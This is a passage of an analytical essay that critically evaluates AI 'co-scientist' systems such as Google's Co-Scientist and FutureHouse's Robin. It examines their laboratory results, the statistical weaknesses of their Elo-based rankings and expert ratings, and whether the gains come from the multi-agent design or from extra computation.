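Penadés accepts much of this. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he has said, and he credits the system with putting the bits together. But the answer still surprised him so much that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer.

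The last step had also been hard for the experts. In 2023 they thought that a cf-PICI could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later learned that it can also pick up tails floating outside cells. Co-Scientist may have reached the answer quickly because it overlooked the restriction the experts believed in. If so, it was partly lucky, since ignoring what experts believe usually leads to worse hypotheses, but it also benefited from not sharing their assumptions, which is an advantage of consulting an outside person or system.

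I would not dismiss the result because its parts were in print.

Many good hypotheses combine findings that nobody had connected, and the resistance study is decent evidence that Co-Scientist can do this. The evidence would be better if the people who chose the background reading hadn't already known the answer. A cleaner test would give the same page and papers to phage biologists outside the group and count how many proposed tail piracy. Penadés and his co-authors did compare Co-Scientist with other language models, which is a useful control because an ordinary chatbot might make the same connection from the same two papers.

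Penadés and Costa aren't neutral judges of the system either, because they co-authored the *Nature* paper and, according to Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*, the team is now working with Google to develop the platform.

### How Robin divides the work

In all three studies, people interpreted the experimental results. Robin, a system from FutureHouse, gives part of that job to an AI agent. Robin's agents read the literature and propose drugs and experiments. Scientists do the laboratory work and upload their data, which an agent called Finch analyses. Robin then uses the analysis to propose follow-up tests.

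Robin's main demonstration was on dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease that destroys central vision. Robin proposed treating the disease by helping cells at the back of the eye clear debris. After the first drug tests, Finch's analysis identified a compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Robin suggested measuring gene activity in the treated cells, and in a later round proposed ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

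A similar loop would have been useful in the KIRA6 study. When the drug worked in KG-1a cells but did poorly in MOLM-13 cells, an agent with access to the data could have looked for differences between the lines and proposed the next experiment. With the Co-Scientist described in *Nature*, a scientist has to do the analysis and start again with a new goal. However, a mistake in the loop's analysis can misdirect the next round, and a scientist who hasn't worked through the data is less likely to notice it.

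Outsiders can also examine Robin more easily. *The more you automate, the less you see*, which compares several AI scientist systems, lists it as open source. The results don't show which system is better, because the systems worked on different diseases and their laboratories measured different things.

### What the August 2026 extension takes over

In some fields, Google's later version of Co-Scientist handles more of the research process than Robin does. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* describes a system that covers hypotheses, experiments and paper writing. How much human work the system replaces depends on the subject.

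| Field | What the system does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Materials science | Designs chemical routes and adapts recipes to the laboratory's equipment | Help run the semi-automated equipment and confirm what it made |
| Biology | Predicts how engineered bacteria will spread | Grow and measure the bacteria |
| Computer science | Designs a program and tests it | Set up the problem and judge the result independently |
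| Paper writing | Produces a complete paper | Review it |

In materials science, the system worked with a reactor for chemical vapour deposition, in which gases react to leave a thin solid layer on a surface. It designed a way to make an MXene, one of a family of very thin layered materials, from safe starting chemicals. The reactor produced a layered material that resembles the intended MXene, but further experiments are needed to confirm its atomic structure.

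The system did better on three known semiconductors: molybdenum disulphide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulphide. It adapted the growth recipes to the laboratory's constraints in minutes, and the researchers then grew a single layer of each material at the first attempt. Finding a recipe that suits a particular furnace usually takes trial and error. The system replaced some of that skilled and rather tedious work, which is different from finding a new material.

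The biology result replaces less, because people had made the measurements that confirmed the system's predictions about *E. coli*.

The system needed the least help in computer science, because it can run its own experiments as code. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that after people had set up the task, the system designed a medical question-answering program called Agent_H without further intervention. Agent_H classifies each question, writes many candidate answers in parallel and refines them. It beat six leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5, on two versions of HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations.

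The system could design and test Agent_H without people, but it still needed people to find out how useful Agent_H was. Three doctors compared its answers with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro in nine categories, without knowing which system had written which answer. According to TechFeed, Agent_H had a statistically significant advantage in only one category, a lower risk of harmful answers. That category is important, but the result could be due to chance. If the two systems were equally good and each of nine independent comparisons had a 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would look significant 37% of the time. The automatic grader's scores also correlated poorly with the doctors' judgements.

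AI can invent results when it writes papers. The extension penalises fabrication and plagiarism as it works, and a separate module checks the numbers in a paper against the logs of the code that produced them and removes claims that don't match. TechFeed reports a hallucination rate of 4% with these safeguards, compared with fabrication rates of 80% to 100% for existing systems. The 30 expert reviewers read 150 papers in all.

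Checking numbers against logs suits computer science, where the log can contain everything that happened in an experiment. It would help much less with a paper on liver organoids, because a program could confirm that an average matches a spreadsheet, but someone in the laboratory would have to verify that the right drug went into the right well.

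## Whether the architecture produces better hypotheses

Some of Co-Scientist's ideas worked in the laboratory, but an ordinary language model given the same questions might also have produced ideas that worked. To credit the architecture, Gottweis and colleagues need an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Hypotheses written later in a run earn higher Elo ratings.
2. A hypothesis with a higher Elo rating is usually a better hypothesis.
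3. The improvement comes from how the agents work together, and not only from the amount of computation they use.

The paper doesn't set the argument out in this form, but its conclusion depends on every step. It reports a lot of data on the ratings, much less on whether the ratings track quality, and very little that separates the effect of the design from the effect of the computation.

### Rising ratings during a run

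The ratings come from 203 research goals that people had entered into Co-Scientist by 3 February 2025. For each goal, the researchers put the hypotheses in the order the system wrote them and split them into ten equal groups. They recorded the highest rating in each group and the average of the ten highest ratings, then averaged both figures across the goals. Both averages rose over the course of the run.

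The groups should be equal in size because the best of many hypotheses is usually better than the best of a few. If ratings followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 points, the best of 10 hypotheses would be about 123 points above average, and the best of 40 about 173. If the last group were four times as large as the first, its top rating would then be about 50 points higher even if its hypotheses were no better on average.

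The article describes the groups both as equal in size and as successive tenths of the generation time. Both descriptions can be true only if the system writes hypotheses at a steady rate, which is unlikely because the Supervisor's weights change. The groups presumably contain equal numbers of hypotheses, in which case group size doesn't make the comparison unfair.

A larger pool doesn't raise the average rating, since every point one hypothesis gains comes from another. Removing low-rated hypotheses can raise it. If a pool of 100 averages 1200 and the system discards 20 that have fallen to 1100, the remaining 80 average 1225. This would favour late hypotheses only if the authors read the early ratings before the removals and the late ratings afterwards, and the article doesn't specify when they read either.

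Match scheduling is a bigger worry. The Ranking agent prioritizes new hypotheses and tends to pair similar ones, so a leading hypothesis will often play against its own revisions. Suppose a leader's rating of 1400 is accurate, and it plays ten equally good revisions that each start at 1200. It should win half of these matches, but the Elo formula gives it about a three-in-four chance of winning the first. With a *K* of 32, its rating would fall to about 1330 on average. The leader would look worse than it is because the revisions' ratings were still too low when it played them.

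Late hypotheses are also at a disadvantage because they have less time to climb from the starting rating of 1200. The two effects work in opposite directions, and the published averages don't show which is larger. A fresh tournament would avoid both. It could include the ten best hypotheses from the first group and the ten best from the last, all starting at 1200, with each of the 190 possible matches run the same number of times.

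The rise is probably real, but only in the sense that Gemini ranks the later hypotheses higher. The Evolution agent starts from the top-ranked hypotheses and has instructions to fix their faults, so it would be surprising if Gemini didn't rank at least some of the results higher.

### Elo ratings and correct answers

Co-Scientist's developers checked its ratings against GPQA, a set of questions with known answers. They had Co-Scientist write and rank many answers to each question, then compared the ratings with the answer key. In early 2025 they reported that higher-rated answers were more likely to be correct, and that the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the diamond set, or about 155 of its 198 questions.

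This result shows that Elo ratings carry some information about correctness on questions with a settled answer, because a judge that scored only writing quality would have been unlikely to produce it.

Higher ratings for correct answers don't show that the tournament is needed to identify them. When a language model answers the same question many times, its most common answer is usually right more often than a single answer. A judge that favoured the most common answer would therefore also rate correct answers higher. The obvious baseline is a majority vote among the same number of Gemini answers, which takes almost no extra computation.

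As with the ablations, a good result on GPQA is also only indirect evidence about untested hypotheses.

### What the experts preferred

Experts judged the hypotheses themselves in a much smaller evaluation, which covered 11 of the 15 expert-written goals. The experts who wrote those 11 goals, all postdoctoral researchers or faculty members, ranked the output of Co-Scientist, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and OpenAI's o1 from 1 (best) to 4, without knowing which system had written which. They also scored novelty and impact out of 5.

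| Measure | Co-Scientist's average | Value for comparison |
|---|---:|---|
| Preference rank, where lower is better | 2.36 | 2.5, the average from random ranking |
| Novelty | 3.64 | 3, the middle of the scale |
| Impact | 3.09 | 3, the middle of the scale |

Co-Scientist had the best average on all three measures, but its lead in preference is slight. The averages match totals of 26, 40 and 34 divided by 11, so it looks as though one expert rated each of the 11 goals. If Co-Scientist had ranked one place lower on just two goals, its average preference rank would have been 2.55, slightly worse than random.

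The article shows the other systems' average ranks only in a chart, but their range can be calculated. Without ties, the four ranks for each goal add up to 10, so the other three systems must have averaged about 2.55 between them. None of them beat 2.36, so none can have averaged worse than about 2.92. If all four systems were equally good, the best average over 11 goals would typically be about 2.1 by chance. The experts' preferences were therefore more evenly spread than random rankings would usually be.

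The chart's error bars can mislead readers because they show "probable errors", an old-fashioned measure that covers only the middle half of the likely values. A 95% interval would be about three times as wide. For example, if the novelty scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, the bar would extend 0.2 points each way, while the 95% interval would extend almost 0.7 points.

The scoring rubric also didn't measure whether a hypothesis was likely to be true. Novelty meant that, as far as the expert knew, nobody had published the idea, and impact meant that it addressed an important open question. The experts may have considered likely truth in their overall ranking, but a bold and mistaken idea could do well on both scores.

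Gottweis and colleagues write that the experts' preferences appear to agree with the Elo ratings. Both put Co-Scientist first, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time with four systems. The authors call the ratings subjective and want further studies before anyone draws reliable conclusions. They are less cautious in their statistics section, where they count the 11 goals among their computational evaluations and say they chose the sample sizes for these evaluations to ensure "robust statistical averaging". Eleven goals are too few to provide that.

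### What the language-model judges preferred

Four language models also ranked the same systems' output, this time on all 15 goals. All four (OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview, and two versions of Gemini 2.0) preferred Co-Scientist.

The OpenAI judges' rankings are stronger evidence than the Gemini judges'. Language models can favour text from their own family, and Co-Scientist runs on Gemini, so favourable rankings from Gemini judges were to be expected. That bias would not explain why the OpenAI judges ranked Co-Scientist above other systems, including OpenAI's o1.

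The four judges could still share a bias towards detailed, well-organised proposals with many citations. Co-Scientist's output had already won a long series of comparisons that another language model judged. The system refines the highest-rated hypotheses and shows the scientist the winners, so it selects for whatever qualities win the Ranking agent's comparisons. It does this even though Elo isn't its "direct optimization target", as Gottweis and colleagues point out, in the sense that nobody trained Gemini to raise it.

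A simple model shows how much this selection could matter. It assumes that the quality of hypotheses follows a bell curve and that the system picks the one its judge scores highest. The table shows how far the pick's quality is above the mean on average, in standard deviations, depending on how closely the judge's scores correlate with quality.

| Judge's correlation with quality | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
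|---|---:|---:|
| 1 (a perfect judge) | 1.54 | 2.51 |
| 0.55 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.78 |

The two lower correlations are close to those that *IdeaScientist* and *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* found between AI judges and people. Going from 10 hypotheses to 100 raises the judge's rating of the winner by about 0.97 standard deviations in every row, but the true gain in quality is 0.53 in the middle row and 0.30 in the bottom one. In this model, more computation produces better hypotheses, but the ratings exaggerate the improvement by a factor of two or three. Ratings from a second judge with the same biases would also exaggerate it.

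There is little field evidence on how reliably current models judge research, according to Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) in *Just Ask the Model*. They compare GPT-5 Pro's ratings of economics and social science papers with paid expert reviews, which they treat as a high-quality but noisy reference. The same caution applies to the expert ratings of Co-Scientist, particularly if each goal had only one expert.

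### Whether highly rated ideas work when people try them

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well ratings of untried ideas predict the results of carrying them out. They recruited 43 researchers in natural language processing and randomly assigned each an idea from either a human expert or a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper on the result. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

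Before the projects began, reviewers rated the language model's ideas higher than the human ones. After the projects, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The model's ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

This is a serious problem for any claim based on ratings of untested ideas, whether the judges are people or models. Even expert reviewers overrated the AI ideas more than the human ones. But the AI ideas came from a 2024 model without Co-Scientist's repeated reviews, which might have caught some of the faults that appeared during the projects. The study also covers only one field, where researchers can test ideas by writing code.

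AI-generated ideas can hold up when carried out. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that a paper by The AI Scientist, the fully automated system, scored above the average acceptance threshold for human authors at a workshop, though they acknowledge that workshops have a lower bar than main conferences. The reviewers could examine results, so their scores are more informative than ratings of a proposal, but one success is little evidence of how often such ideas fail.

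The laboratory and computational tests in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* are a better measure of hypothesis quality than Elo, since how persuasively a recipe is written doesn't affect whether it works in a furnace. To validate Elo, researchers would need to test hypotheses from the top, middle and bottom of a ranking and check whether the top ones succeed more often. The leukaemia study can't be used for this comparison because it tested only drugs that experts had picked from the system's ranked lists.

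### The agents or the computation

Even if the later hypotheses are better, the improvement might come mostly from extra computation rather than from the agents. A run that lasts for hours or days uses far more computation than a single answer from a chatbot.

The main comparison with other models has this problem. For the 15 expert-written goals, Gottweis and colleagues entered Co-Scientist's hypotheses into a tournament against the experts' best guesses and output from five models: o1, o3-mini-high, DeepSeek R1 and the two Gemini models from the expert evaluation. Co-Scientist's rating rose well above the others' as its run went on.

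According to the paper, newer reasoning models such as o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, were competitive while using much less computation and time. This suggests that better training had already given a single model some of what Co-Scientist gets from its agents. But neither of these two models was included in the experts' blinded evaluation or in the ranking by language-model judges.

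Co-Scientist can also beat a single Gemini answer by writing more hypotheses. Suppose Co-Scientist's hypotheses and single Gemini answers are equally good on average, and their quality varies with a standard deviation of 100 Elo points. If Co-Scientist writes 100 hypotheses and perfectly identifies the best, that one will be about 250 points above the average single answer and should beat it 81% of the time. Making many attempts and choosing well among them would be enough to produce this advantage, without debates, critiques or revisions.

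The ablations don't settle whether the architecture produces better hypotheses. Each tests one agent on its own measure, such as review accuracy or GPQA precision, and the article doesn't report holding total computation constant. Removing the Evolution agent, for example, also removes the computation it would have used. In none of the reported ablations did experts compare the whole system's results on open research goals with and without an agent.

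A set of four systems would separate the possible causes much better. The last three would each get the same amount of computation.

| System | What it adds to the one above |
|---|---|
| One Gemini answer, with web search | Nothing, since this is the baseline |
| Many independent answers, ranked in a tournament | More attempts and a way to choose |
| The same, with computation moved to revising the leaders | Refinement |
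| The full Co-Scientist | Separate reviews, critiques and changing weights |

If the last two did no better than the second, the simplest explanation would be that Co-Scientist works by writing many ideas and ranking them. Most of the architecture other than the tournament would then add no value.

Research on other multi-agent systems gives some reason to expect a mixed result. Anthropic (2025), in *How we built our multi-agent research system*, reported that a lead agent with several helpers beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test of research questions. Its multi-agent systems also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. On a separate test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so an advantage that large could come mostly from using more tokens.

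In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared single-agent and multi-agent systems that had the same tools and token budgets. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parallel parts, agents under a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, every multi-agent design did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

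Co-Scientist's work includes both kinds of task. Writing and reviewing 100 separate hypotheses is easy to divide among agents, and the Supervisor coordinates them centrally, so this part resembles the successful case. Working out whether extra phosphate on a pore protein would eventually kill a motor neuron requires a chain of steps that depend on each other. Splitting that chain among agents could lose information at each handover, although deep verification involves some of this loss by design, to keep a persuasive explanation from hiding a weak claim.

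More computation can make results worse. In *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024), which the *Nature* paper cites, Chen and colleagues found that systems that vote among many answers can improve at first and then decline as the number of model calls grows, because voting helps on easy questions and hurts on hard ones. If a model is right 60% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of 5 votes is right 68% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If the model is right only 40% of the time on a two-way choice, majorities of 5 and 101 are right 32% and 2% of the time.

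A tournament could fail in a similar way on goals where Gemini usually prefers the wrong hypothesis, and the Elo ratings would still keep rising, so the lack of a plateau in them is weaker evidence than it sounds. Gottweis and colleagues expect more computation to bring further gains only if the goal is tractable and suits a search through many possibilities, but a scientist with a new problem may not know in advance whether it meets those conditions.

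### Improving on the experts' own guesses

Co-Scientist also refined the experts' best guesses for the 15 goals. The Elo ratings of the refined versions rose over time, at first about as fast as those of the system's own hypotheses, and later surpassed them.

If this holds up, scientists have a good reason to enter their own ideas early in a run. An expert's guess may draw on knowledge that isn't in the literature, such as which experiments tend to fail, and Co-Scientist can add the details and supporting papers.

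The only evidence for this finding is again the Elo rating, and these comparisons are especially open to bias towards well-presented answers. An expert asked for a best guess might write a few sentences. Gemini would probably rate a version with a mechanism, citations and an experimental plan higher, even if the central idea were the same. The authors call the finding preliminary.

The legend to the paper's figure on these tests contains a stronger claim, that Co-Scientist generates "higher quality and novel hypotheses" than human experts. The blinded evaluation can't support this because it compared Co-Scientist only with other AI systems. To test the claim, a second group of experts could compare the original guesses, the refined versions and the system's own hypotheses, after an editor had put them all into the same format and length. This would also test whether the refinement improved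 the ideas or just the writing.

### Moving the design to a newer model

Gottweis and colleagues expect their architecture to produce significantly better hypotheses with newer models, and they name Gemini 3, GPT 5.4 and Opus 4.6.

It is unclear whether the architecture would still add much to a model better than Gemini 2.0. The framework can probably run on other models, since a programmer can send the same prompts to any of them. Co-Scientist would probably perform better with a better model, but the improvement could come mostly from the model itself.

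A July 2026 article by Google DeepMind gives a reason for doubt. Google DeepMind wrote that early "scaffolding", the code around a model that gives it structure, memory and tools, was built for particular agents, with detailed instructions on how to plan and carry out tasks. This scaffolding often transferred poorly to other agent systems, and even to later generations of the models it relied on. The article doesn't make this point about Co-Scientist, but Co-Scientist's hand-written roles and strategies fit the description fairly well.

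Detailed instructions can become a handicap when they make up for weaknesses that a later model may not have. For instance, the Generation agent's debate prompt makes Gemini criticise and revise a proposal before settling on it. The July article describes current models as exploring and revising in extended steps on their own before they commit to an answer. For such a model, a prescribed debate of three to five turns might repeat work it has already done or cut short a better line of reasoning. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found across tasks that once a single agent succeeded about 45% of the time, adding agents tended to bring little benefit or make results worse.

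Literature search should stay useful as models improve, because a model's training data can't include papers published later. The context memory should too, as long as runs produce more text than a model can handle at once. The separate reviewing and debating roles are less certain to stay useful, because their value depends on how well a model detects its own mistakes without them.

Better models could also make ranking more important. According to Google DeepMind, agents have made ideas easier to generate but not easier to test in experiments. If a single prompt to a new model yields 50 plausible hypotheses and a laboratory can test three, the scientist mainly needs help choosing among them. The tournament would then be the most useful part of Co-Scientist, if its ratings predict which experiments will succeed.
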